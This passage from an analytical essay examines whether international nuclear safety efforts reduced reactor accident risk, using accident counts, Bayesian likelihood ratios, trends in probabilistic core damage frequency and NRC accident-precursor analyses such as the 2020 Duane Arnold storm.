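which is twice the true rate. The estimated rate after the reform is correct on average. The useless reform thus appears, on average, to coincide with a drop from 2λ to λ, which is the very halving that the power calculation was looking for. More generally, if the reform comes right after accident number k, the earlier rate is too high by a factor of k/(k − 1), so the bias shrinks as accidents accumulate. The average owes a lot to histories in which both accidents came very early. In the median history the overestimate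 is only about 19%.

The result depends heavily on whether the later period starts just before or just after Chernobyl. If it starts the day before the explosion, there was one accident in the first 3,760 reactor-years and two in the 16,800 since, so the later rate is 0.45 times the earlier one (p = 0.45). If it starts the day after, Chernobyl counts in the earlier period and the ratio drops to 0.11 (p = 0.09), even though reactor safety regimes did not change between those two dates.

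One remedy is to leave out the accident that determined the date and compare the rest. Without Chernobyl, there was one accident on each side of April 1986, and the p-value rises back to 0.33. The bias is milder for October 1996, because the ten years between Chernobyl and the treaty had no major accident and count towards the earlier period. But there would probably have been no treaty in 1996 without Chernobyl. Leaving Chernobyl out gives rates of 1.2 per 10,000 before the treaty and 0.8 after it, with a p-value of 0.63.

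Accidents expose faults, and fixing those faults lowers the risk. A defender of the regime can therefore fairly object that if Chernobyl led operators to correct dangerous practices, an analysis without Chernobyl discards the event that made the improvement possible. But a real improvement and a return to ordinary luck both predict fewer accidents after a bad one, and there are too few accidents for the counts to distinguish the two. Evidence about which faults were fixed, and at which plants, would distinguish them.

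The regime has no single start date, so the next table tries other dates. It uses the IAEA's published totals where they exist, including just over 7,200 reactor-years at the end of 1994 (*Nuclear Power Status in 1994*) and 8,577 at the end of 1997 (*Nuclear Power Status in 1998*, 1998). The other totals are sums of the number of reactors operating each year. This method gives about 8,200 for the end of 1996, within 1% of the official figure.

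| Start of the later period | Reactor-years before | Accidents before and after | Ratio of accident rates | One-sided p-value | Ratio of melted-reactor rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OSART mission, August 1983 | 2,850 | 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Early Notification Convention in force, October 1986 | 3,950 | 2 and 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| WANO founded, May 1989 | 5,000 | 2 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
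| Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted, 1994 | 7,200 | 2 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety in force, 1996 | 8,135 | 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| First review meeting, April 1999 | 9,150 | 2 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| IAEA action plan, September 2011 | 14,600 | 3 and 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The accident rate is lower in the later period for every date, but none of the p-values is below 0.05. The lowest p-value is for October 1986, six months after Chernobyl, the date among the seven for which regression to the mean should be strongest. The apparent improvement then shrinks steadily for later dates up to 1999, because each one adds more quiet years to the earlier period. An analyst who reported only the best of the seven results would also have to correct for having tested all seven dates.

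The change is in the same direction for every start date, but this is weaker support than seven independent tests would give, because all seven rows use the same three accidents.

### Longer lists of accidents

So far the test has used only the three famous accidents, and a longer list gives a very different result. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a list of ten core melts, based on Cochran's, that counts Fukushima once. Nine of the ten happened before the end of 1996. If the rate had never changed, the chance of nine or more falling in that period would be about 0.0015. On this list, the average rate was almost certainly lower after 1996 than before.

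That is real evidence of improvement, but part of it comes from a mismatch in the data. The list includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California (1959) and the experimental Stationary Low-Power Reactor in Idaho (1961). Neither is in the IAEA database of power reactors, so the test counts their accidents without their operating time. Dropping both raises the p-value to 0.008, still well below 0.05.

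The bigger problem with crediting the regime is that most of the fall in the accident rate came long before the Convention on Nuclear Safety, OSART or WANO existed. Five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, in only about 420 reactor-years of operation, a rate of around 120 per 10,000 reactor-years. From 1970 to 1996 there were four accidents in 7,700 reactor-years, or about 5 per 10,000, and since then there has been one, or 0.8 per 10,000. Most of the fall coincided with engineers' move from small, novel reactors to standard commercial designs.

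If the comparison starts in 1970, the p-value for a change in 1996 is 0.07. It rises to 0.16 without the 1989 event at Greifswald, which Rose and Sweeting's lists did not count as a core melt. Their own list of four accidents gives 0.17 over the whole period. The evidence for an improvement at the time of the treaty therefore depends mostly on accidents before 1970.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also fitted a model in which the accident rate declines by a constant percentage each year. They estimate a decline of about 11% a year, which halves the rate every six years and is highly significant. They suggest that the trend may combine stricter regulation, better technology and investment in safety, which their model cannot separate. Although the model has no break in 1996, it predicts only about 0.5 core melts between 1997 and 2011, and there was one. A smooth decline that began in the 1950s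 thus accounts for the whole difference between the two periods, leaving no further drop to attribute to the treaty.

The treaty may still have had an effect. Rates cannot keep falling by 11% a year forever, and perhaps the improvement would have stopped in the 1990s without new pressure on operators. But showing this would require evidence from outside the accident list, because the list is equally compatible with a trend that would have continued without the treaty.

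### A model that Fukushima overturned

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque doubted their trend model because it treats accidents in different years as independent, even though most reactors that run this year also ran last year, with the same equipment and often the same people. They preferred a model in which the accident rate drifts over time and old evidence gradually becomes less relevant.

The model updates a running record of accidents and reactor-years, as a Bayesian analyst would, but gives older data less weight. At the start of each year it multiplies the weight of everything in the record by a number between 0 and 1, then adds the new year's accidents and reactor-years. If that number were 1, an accident in 1959 would be as informative about next year as an accident last month. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated it at 0.814, so an accident loses about 19% of its weight each year and has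 only 13% left after ten years.

This model's estimate for 2010, after two decades without a core melt, was 0.44 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Adding Fukushima raised it to 19.5, a 44-fold increase, though the paper's abstract describes it as tenfold. The same accident raised the constant-rate model's estimate by only 8% and slightly more than tripled the estimate from the model with a steady trend.

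The model's risk estimate for 2011 was about as high as its estimate for 1980, so a single accident reversed three decades of apparent progress. A researcher using the model at the end of 2010 could have reported that risk had fallen to a historic low under the international regime, but a year later would have reported that it was back to its level before most of the regime existed.

With 433 reactors, a rate of 19.5 per 10,000 implies a 57% chance of another core melt within a year, but none followed. One missed forecast at 57% is weak evidence against a model, and this model's estimate would have fallen after each year without a core melt. Still, few engineers would believe that the danger from the world's reactors rose 44-fold in March 2011, since almost all of the same reactors were running before and after.

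Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase in the estimated risk after Fukushima as realistic. Evidence emerged in the 1980s that earthquakes in the area had been followed by waves over ten metres high. They argue that the operator ignored this evidence and that the Japanese regulator was too close to the industry to insist on action. Other plants probably have similar weaknesses, so they think Fukushima revealed an existing risk. This is a good reason to revise one's beliefs about reactor safety, but it depends on what investigators learned about the flood defences and the regulator's closeness to the industry. A tenth accident with an unrelated cause would have raised the model's estimate just as much.

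The case for a model that gives recent accidents more weight also weakens when the list of accidents is short. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, compared three definitions of an accident over 1952 to 2012. They found that the independence assumption failed once they included less serious accidents as well as major disasters. For major disasters alone, there are too few events to tell whether recent ones deserve more weight. The analyst still has to choose a weighting, and that choice can affect the results more than any plausible effect of the regime.

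### Weak evidence is still evidence

A Bayesian would object to much of this reasoning. Significance tests divide results at a p-value of 0.05, but evidence comes in degrees. If the record is more probable under a halved accident rate than under an unchanged one, it supports a halving to some extent, even if the result is not statistically significant on any test.

The likelihood ratio measures this support. It is the probability of the record if the rate halved, divided by the probability of the same record if it did not change. Take the earlier rate as 2.5 per 10,000 again, so that an unchanged rate would produce m = 3 accidents in the 12,000 later reactor-years and a halved rate would produce 1.5. By the Poisson formula, the likelihood ratio for x accidents is

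e^(m/2) / 2^x

The record of one accident since 1996 is about 2.2 times as probable if the accident rate halved as if it stayed the same. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a halving at 69%.

Counting the three melted reactors separately, rather than as one accident, gives a ratio of about 0.56, and the same person should lower the chance of a halving to 36%. With the exact totals, the ratio is 2.3 for one accident and 0.58 for three.

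Counting accidents is better than counting meltdowns here, because the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent and the ratio of 0.56 therefore overstates the evidence against an improvement. The record seems to slightly favour a lower accident rate after 1996. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the earlier rate is known. Since that rate comes from only two accidents, one can allow for the uncertainty by comparing only how the accidents split between the two periods. This lowers the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability of an improvement to 60%.

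No other hypothesis about the later rate fits much better than a halving. The best-fitting rate, one accident in 12,000 reactor-years, makes the observed count only 2.5 times as probable as an unchanged rate does. For a tenfold reduction, the ratio is 1.5. Even if there had been no accident since 1996, the ratio for a halving would have been only 4.5. The count is stronger evidence against a large increase in the rate. One accident is ten times as probable with an unchanged rate as with a doubled one, again assuming that the earlier rate was 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years.

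These ratios, however, compare accident rates, not the reasons for them. "The regime halved the rate" and "better national regulators halved the rate" predict the same number of accidents, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Suppose someone initially assigns a 40% probability to no change, 40% to a halving for reasons unrelated to the regime, and 20% to a halving because of the regime. A likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favour of a halving changes these to 23%, 51% and 26%. Thirty years of worldwide experience since the treaty took effect should therefore raise this person's belief that the regime halved the rate by six percentage points, and their belief in the other explanation by eleven.

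## Trends in calculated core damage frequency

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so engineers usually measure progress by calculated risk. In a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), they calculate a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people, all of which fail often enough to count. Owners and regulators can repeat the calculation every few years to get a trend for λ₁, the risk in the actual world, even at plants that have never damaged a core.

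### How failure rates become a CDF

The calculation starts from initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of the electricity grid. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and follow every path to see whether it ends in core damage. To find the probability of each failure, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. The CDF is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

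Take a made-up plant that loses the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails 2% of the time when needed. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the batteries run out, and 10% of the time they do not manage it. If the diesels failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and this path would contribute

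0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

core damage events per reactor-year.

But the two diesels may share a bad batch of fuel, a maintenance mistake or a flooded basement. Suppose one diesel failure in 20 has a common cause that disables both. This adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the chance of losing both, raising it to about 0.0014, and the path's contribution rises to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. A third diesel would cut the contribution fiftyfold if the failures were independent, but only from 4.2 to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ if the common cause disables all three.

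Early analysts sometimes ignored dependence between failures. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts how in 1966 General Electric estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. The company assumed that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities.

A calculated CDF can fall because the plant has become safer or because an analyst has revised the model. If grid losses and diesel failures both became half as common, the made-up plant's figure would fall from 4.2 to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. If the owner bought a portable generator that works half the time, the figure would halve. It would also halve, though the plant would be no safer, if an analyst found that the batteries last longer than the old model assumed, so that operators run out of time in only 5% of cases.

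### The American trend

The average calculated core damage frequency of American reactors has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. NEI attributes this mainly to better equipment performance, plant upgrades and programmes that use risk calculations to set priorities. It adds that better models now show the actual risk more clearly, so part of the fall may come from changes in the calculations rather than in the reactors.

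To remove the effect of modelling changes, NEI took the NRC's computer models for six common plant types and ran each one twice, changing only the data on initiating events and equipment failures. One run used current data, and the other used NRC data from before the risk-based programmes began.

| Plant type | CDF per 100,000 reactor-years, old data | CDF per 100,000 reactor-years, current data | Improvement factor |
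|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse four-loop | 9.8 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| General Electric BWR/4 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| General Electric BWR/5 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| General Electric BWR/6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Calculated core damage frequency (CDF) fell by an average factor of 4.3. Rarer initiating events account for a factor of 3.0 and more reliable components for 2.1. These gains are partly offset because equipment is out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often, mainly because the NRC now allows longer outages and more maintenance while the reactor is running. The separate factors do not multiply to exactly 4.3 because each CDF is a sum over many paths to core damage, and different improvements affect different paths.

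This is good evidence of a real improvement. NEI has an interest in the result, but the models and data came from the regulator. Siu and colleagues note that many of a model's uncertainties affect the difference between two of its runs less than they affect either result alone. Part of the improvement also appears in event counts, with unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States falling from more than 250 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 50.

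Dividing the tenfold fall by 4.3 leaves a factor of 2.3 for everything else. New hardware and better procedures could account for it, and because the test left them out, NEI thinks 4.3 understates the improvement. But changes in modelling could account for it just as well. If hardware and procedures halved the risk, modelling and other causes account for only a further factor of 1.15. If they cut the risk fivefold, newer models must have roughly doubled the calculated figure, as can happen when analysts add hazards they used to leave out. The six plants may also differ from the fleet average.

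The gap therefore cannot show how much of the fall is real. The factor of 4.3 is not a firm minimum either, because the older failure rates were estimated from less experience and may have been too high.

Siu and colleagues report a much smaller improvement than NEI. Plant studies from the mid-1990s implied that a fleet of 100 American reactors would have one core damage accident about every 100 years. Later studies, most of them from 2008 or after, imply one about every 200 years. Siu and colleagues attribute this halving partly to actual plant changes and partly to better modelling, but they don't say how much each contributed, so the fraction that reflects a real reduction in risk is unknown.

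The difference probably arises because Siu and colleagues used studies that cover fires, floods and earthquakes as well as internal events, meaning equipment failures and operator errors inside the plant. If internal events caused 8 core damage events per 100,000 reactor-years and other hazards caused 4, a tenfold fall in the internal part alone would cut the total from 12 to 4.8, a factor of only 2.5.

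Comparing studies of different scope can also hide a trend. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 implied one core melt in 200 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, the same as the latest figure. But it gave no numbers for earthquakes, or for fires and floods inside the plant, and Siu and colleagues consider the match largely a coincidence.

A 2022 review by the NRC's research office covered 51 measures of plant safety. Thaggard, who directed the office's division of risk analysis, presented it in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*. Eight measures had clearly improved, including the number of reactor shutdowns, the frequency of grid losses and the CDF from internal events. One had worsened, because plants now take longer to get grid power back. In the made-up plant, longer grid losses would offset part of the benefit of having fewer of them. Thirty-two of the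 measures showed no trend.

Thaggard cautions that the large fall in average CDF covers only internal events and that external hazards can add significantly to the risk. He found that safety improved less after 2000 than in the decade before. He names two domestic American measures as possible causes of the improvement: greater use of risk calculations in decisions, and the station blackout rule, a 1988 NRC regulation for plants that lose all their alternating-current power.

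### Finland and Japan

Calculated risk has fallen in Finland too. Soukki and Julin (2024), in *Risk Informing Regulatory Oversight of Nuclear Facilities in Finland*, report that every operating Finnish reactor now has a CDF below 1 in 100,000 a year. Finland requires this of new reactors and sets it as a target for old ones. Some of the changes behind the fall are physical. At Olkiluoto 1 and 2, for example, the owner installed another way to inject coolant and made a backup water system independent of seawater cooling.

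Soukki and Julin, who work for the Finnish regulator, warn that long-term comparisons of CDF reflect changes in the models as well as in the plants. Finland's first assessments, submitted in 1989, covered only internal events. The owners have since added fires, external hazards and shutdown periods, which all raise the calculated CDF and may hide some of the improvement. Finland made these assessments compulsory in 1984, two years before Chernobyl and twelve before the Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force.

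A comparison of Japan and the United States suggests that modelling can strongly affect calculated CDFs. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares CDFs for 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors, published up to 2025, with those for 26 American ones of the same generation. The Japanese average was 2.5 per million reactor-years and the American average 24, counting only internal events at power and leaving out internal flooding where possible. The CDF reported for Takahama 3 and 4, which date from the 1980s, was 0.75 per million, lower than the 1.2 calculated for a new Mitsubishi design once planned for Texas.

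Narukawa and colleagues do not conclude that Japanese reactors are ten times safer than American ones. The separate backup facilities that Japanese owners added after Fukushima lower CDF by only about half. Japanese analysts also make different modelling choices and use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower than the American rates. The age of the studies cannot explain the gap either, because later reports in the sample do not clearly give lower CDFs than earlier ones.

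If differences in modelling practice explain most of that gap, their effect is nearly as large as the whole American fall since the early 1990s. Practice probably varies less within one country over time than between two countries, so the gap does not show that the American trend is an illusion. But nobody can infer a tenfold gain in safety from a tenfold fall in calculated CDF without knowing how the models changed. The models are still changing. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists a workshop on 7 January 2026 for the regulator and industry to discuss making the assessments more realistic. If the present models are too pessimistic, more realistic ones will lower the calculated CDF again without any change to the plants.

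### Testing the models against accidents

Raju argues that accidents happen far more often than the models predict. He counted eight damaged reactors in the 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. He compared this record with the core damage frequencies claimed for three designs that India was buying or considering, which were 7.1 per 10 million reactor-years for the French EPR, 5.1 for the American AP1000 and 1 for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

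At the EPR's claimed rate, that much operation would produce 0.011 damaged reactors on average. Raju started from a prior that treats all accident rates as equally likely and updated it with the record. If m is the expected number of damaged reactors at the claimed rate, and n is the number observed, the probability that the true rate is as low as claimed is approximately

m^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For the EPR, this probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers n from 8 to 6 and raises the probability to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still practically zero.

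To allow for improvements in reactors, Raju let the accident rate decline exponentially as the world gained operating experience, by up to 50-fold in total. The probability that the rate at the end of 2012 was as low as the EPR's claimed core damage frequency rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 × 10⁻¹¹ with Fukushima counted as one accident. He concludes that the models used to calculate core damage frequency cannot be right even for newer reactors.

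This conclusion does not follow, because the EPR, the AP1000 and the Kudankulam reactors had not started up by the end of 2012 and so added nothing to the record. Siu and colleagues give calculated CDFs of 0.04 to 2 per million reactor-years for new designs, compared with an average of about 50 for existing American reactors. The designers thus claim that new reactors are much safer than the ones that melted. Raju estimates the current average rate for the whole world fleet, which could be high even if the claims about new designs are true.

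Raju's calculation also depends heavily on the 50-fold limit, which excludes the designers' claim almost by assumption. If the accident rate had fallen 50-fold to the EPR's claimed rate, the expected number of accidents over the whole record would have been only about 0.14. Even with Fukushima counted once, the observed average rate is more than 500 times the EPR's claimed rate.

A fairer test compares the record with calculations for existing reactors. The American studies of the mid-1990s gave an average core damage frequency of about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with the three major accidents. Raju's list of six accidents fits much less well, because the chance of six or more in 15,247 reactor-years at that rate is about 0.5%. But his list includes a 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent that melted 50 kilograms of fuel and a 1980 one that melted a single channel. Both may have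 melted too little fuel to count as core damage in a PSA.

Raju makes a stronger argument when he doubts that anyone can know a rate as low as 7 in 10 million reactor-years. To confirm it from experience with 95% confidence, EPRs would have to run for about 4 million reactor-years without an accident, or roughly 10,000 years for a fleet the size of today's. He also cites the Boeing 787, which was then a new design. Boeing estimated that the airliner's batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

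He finds further evidence in the reactor suppliers' refusal to accept even limited liability. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor up to India's liability cap of 25 billion rupees should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal suggests that the suppliers do not rely on their own figures, although they may also have feared that a future government would ignore the cap.

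### What the models leave out

The risk researcher Didier Sornette and two colleagues argue in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that PSAs miss how extreme accidents develop. Analysts usually treat a plant as a closed system with a single reactor and a sound safety culture, and they consider only unintentional failures. They also tend to neglect cascades, where one failure causes others. At Fukushima, an external hazard struck several reactors at once and disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency diesels. Raju calculates that if each diesel had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

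Sornette and his colleagues also compared predicted losses with a list of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents. They found that events costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as predicted. The comparison overstates the error in modern PSAs, because the predictions date from the 1970s and the list covers many kinds of nuclear facility. Sornette and his colleagues accept that PSAs are useful for finding weak points in a plant, and say that specialists stopped treating the results as the true risk long ago.

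Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) criticize CDF on more mathematical grounds in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*. Analysts calculate CDF as the rate of initiating events multiplied by the probability that the protections are unavailable. They normally estimate this probability for an arbitrary moment, but the calculation needs the probability at the moment an initiating event occurs, and the event itself may disable the protections. In the made-up plant, both diesels are unavailable about 0.14% of the time. If one grid loss in 100 comes from a flood that also destroys both diesels, they will be unavailable after 1.1% of grid losses, eight times as often.

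Wortman and colleagues argue that this dependence can only make the true CDF higher than the calculated one, and that there are no data to correct the error. They conclude that regulators should stop using CDF. That conclusion seems too strong, because a PSA can include the flood as an initiating event and assume that it destroys the diesels. Full-scope studies treat known external hazards in roughly this way. The remaining bias comes from connections that analysts have missed or wrongly dismissed as too rare.

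Risks missing from a model can distort the trend in calculated CDF as well as its level. The trend will still be right if the model leaves out the same proportion of the risk every time, but owners mostly fix the weaknesses that their models reveal. Suppose a plant has a modelled risk of 10 core damage events per 100,000 reactor-years and an equal unmodelled risk. If the owner cuts the modelled risk to 1, the calculated CDF falls tenfold, while the true CDF falls by less than half, from 20 to 11.

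Reported uncertainty ranges do not cover this problem. Siu and colleagues found that in most of the full-scope 1980s studies they examined, the top of the range was at least about ten times the bottom. Those ranges mostly reflect uncertain failure rates and leave out doubts about the models.

### Who made the risk fall

Even a perfectly measured fall in CDF would describe only λ₁, the risk with the regime, and the regime's effect also depends on λ₀, the risk without it. NEI credits the American improvement to the owners' safety culture, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a strong and independent NRC, and the NRC's use of risk calculations. All of these are American, and WANO appears in NEI's report mainly as a source of performance statistics.

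Owners also had a commercial motive, because the reliable equipment that lowers CDF also lets them sell more electricity. The typical American reactor was available to generate about 63% of its potential output in 1980 and 91% in 2000.

International efforts may still have contributed to domestic improvements. If an American operator replaced a faulty valve after reading a foreign incident report, the valve's failure rate and the plant's CDF would both fall. The calculated CDF would be the same if the operator had found the fault without the report.

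Some of what the regime tries to improve hardly affects calculated CDF. NEI explains that analysts assume a plant complies fully with its regulations. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, call this assumption untrue and think that better regulators around the world could be a significant source of safety improvements. If peer reviews, or the independent regulators that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires, made operators more likely to follow the rules, equipment might fail less often, and CDF would reflect that part of the benefit. It would miss the rest, because the model already assumes compliance. A trend in CDF could therefore understate the regime's effect as easily as it could overstate it by including improvements the regime did not cause.

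A PSA is more useful for judging a particular change. If an international review team recommended an extra pump, analysts could remove the pump from the model and recalculate the CDF to see how much the pump reduces risk. They would still need to know whether the owner would have installed it anyway. They cannot learn that from the model, but they sometimes can from the history of an individual plant, as with the upgrades of Soviet-designed reactors.

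## Precursor events in the United States and elsewhere

A precursor is an event or fault that did not damage a reactor's core but would have if further failures had occurred. One occurred in March 2011 at Fukushima Daini, the neighbour of Fukushima Daiichi. The same earthquake and tsunami struck both plants, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the operators kept its reactors cool. Precursors are hundreds of times as common as core melts, so counting them might reveal changes in safety that the accident record cannot.

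Several countries analyse precursors, and the NRC publishes its results. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study advised the NRC in 1978 to analyse real events with the study's methods. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. One motive was doubt about whether the study had covered every route to core damage, according to Coyne's *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024).

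### From event report to probability

American operators must report certain events and equipment faults to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every report and calculate a probability for those that might be precursors. If an event such as a loss of grid power disturbed the plant, they calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was faulty but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

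If the made-up plant with two diesel generators loses grid power while both diesels work, the chance that both then fail is 0.0014 and the chance that nobody restores power in time is 0.1, so the CCDP is 1.4 in 10,000. If one diesel is broken for three months but the plant keeps grid power, the fault raises the probability of core damage by about 14 in a million.

A fault counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. An event that disturbs the plant counts if its conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is at least 1 in a million or the plant's own CCDP for losing its normal means of removing heat, whichever is higher. This rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant ones to Congress.

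Because thresholds differ between plants, a riskier event can fail to count as a precursor while a less risky one does. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana caused a shutdown with a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 6 in a million. It did not count because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. Four months later, a loss of grid power at South Texas did count, with a CCDP of 4 in a million.

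### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a line of violent thunderstorms hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Gusts of up to about 130 miles an hour damaged all six of its outside power sources. Both emergency diesel generators started and ran until operators reconnected the plant to the grid about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer.

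*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculated the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) using the regulator's computer model of the plant, with inputs changed to match the event.

| Input to the model | What happened | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the grid because of weather | It occurred | Certain |
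| All other initiating events | None occurred | Zero |
| Strainer for the second diesel | It clogged | Failed, but operators can bypass it |
| Diesel-driven fire pump | It was under maintenance | Out of service, but operators can restore it |
| Grid power back within 12 hours | It was not possible | Failed |
| Grid power back within 24 hours | It was possible after about 23 hours | 0.002 chance of failure |
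| Both diesel generators | They worked | Normal chance of failure |

In the last row, the analyst keeps the diesels' normal chance of failure even though they worked, because they could have failed. Otherwise every event that ended well would have a CCDP of zero.

The mean conditional core damage probability was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. In the most likely path to core damage, which contributed 35% of the total, both emergency diesels fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. Duane Arnold was especially vulnerable because it had only two emergency diesels and no neighbouring reactor to supply it with power. Inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

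Without the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after Fukushima, the CCDP would have been about ten times as high, at 7.8 in 1,000, and the storm would have been the first significant precursor since 2002. A count of precursors does not show this benefit, because the storm would have counted as one precursor with or without the equipment.

The calculation also required a lot of judgement. Hunter made more than ten changes to the standard model, mostly to give credit for equipment and actions that it left out. Dividing or multiplying the assumed rate of human error with the portable equipment by five gives a CCDP range of 5.8 to 19 in 10,000.

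### Ten years of American precursors

The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since its precursor programme began (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). In 2024, operators filed 165 event reports. Staff analysed 24 of them in detail and identified ten precursors, one of which was a fault with no event report.

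Precursor events showed no significant trend over the ten years (p = 0.6). Of the nine categories Hunter tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors showed a trend, a decline (p = 0.05). One such result in nine tests could easily be due to chance.

The big decline came earlier. Hunter (2021), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*, counted 114 precursors for 2011 to 2020, with a steep downward trend (p = 0.00001). That decade shares six years with 2015–2024, so 2011–2014 must have had about 40 more precursors than 2021–2024. The fleet shrank by only about a tenth in that time, too little to explain much of the difference.

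Two storms account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. One hit Duane Arnold. The other, Hurricane Ida, cut off Waterford's grid power in August 2021, and the NRC assigned that event a conditional core damage probability of 5 in 10,000. No event in the decade reached 1 in 1,000. The NRC also found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include significant precursors.

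### Statistical power

The 74 precursors occurred in roughly 950 reactor-years, a rate of about 0.08 per reactor-year. This is 320 times the accident rate of 2.5 per 10,000 used earlier to calculate statistical power. Detecting a halving of the rate with 80% power therefore takes about 250 reactor-years instead of 80,000. The American fleet has 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so it would accumulate 250 reactor-years in less than three years.

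Precursors also provide a better baseline than accidents. With only two accidents before 1996, the power of the accident test could never rise above about 15%. A before-and-after comparison using 74 precursors as the earlier record would reach 80% power in about four years, or somewhat longer in practice because not all precursors are independent. For example, a single diesel failure at Susquehanna in April 2024 counted as two precursors, one for each reactor.

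But this test detects changes in the number of precursors, and that number is a poor guide to risk. If operators had prevented half of the 72 lesser precursors, the count would have fallen by almost half but the total risk by only about 18%. If they had prevented the two large ones, the risk would have fallen by 65% but the count only from 74 to 72, too small a change for any test to detect.

It is possible to calculate how much power remains when precursors are weighted by their risk. If the two storms, at 8 and 5 in 10,000, make up 65% of the total, all 74 probabilities add up to about 0.002. Write cᵢ for the probability assigned to precursor i. The typical random error in the total, as a fraction of the total, is then about

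√(Σcᵢ²) / Σcᵢ

which comes to roughly 48%. For a plain count of n events, this fraction is 1/√n, so a count of four has an error of 50%. Ten years of American precursors therefore measure risk about as precisely as four accidents would.

That still improves on the accident record, but detecting a halving of the risk, rather than of the count, would take about 45 years of data from the American reactor fleet.

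Studying one dangerous type of event can be more informative than adding up all precursors. Both of the dominant precursors were losses of grid power. Idaho National Laboratory found that these losses became significantly rarer at American plants between 2013 and 2022 (p = 0.002).

### Estimating core damage frequency from precursors

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, went further and used precursors to estimate CDF itself. Suppose that N sequences of events could lead to core damage. Each starts with some condition, such as the loss of the grid, and if that condition occurs, core damage follows with probability CCDPᵢ. The expected number of core damage events is the sum over all N sequences of

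CCDPᵢ × Pr(condition i occurs)

Nobody knows the full list of sequences, but operating experience provides a sample of the conditions that occur. Wheatley and colleagues therefore approximate the expected number by

Σ CCDPᵢ

over the precursors that actually happened, and divide by the reactor-years of operation. Twenty precursors of 1 in 1,000 each, in 1,000 reactor-years, would give a CDF of 2 per 100,000.

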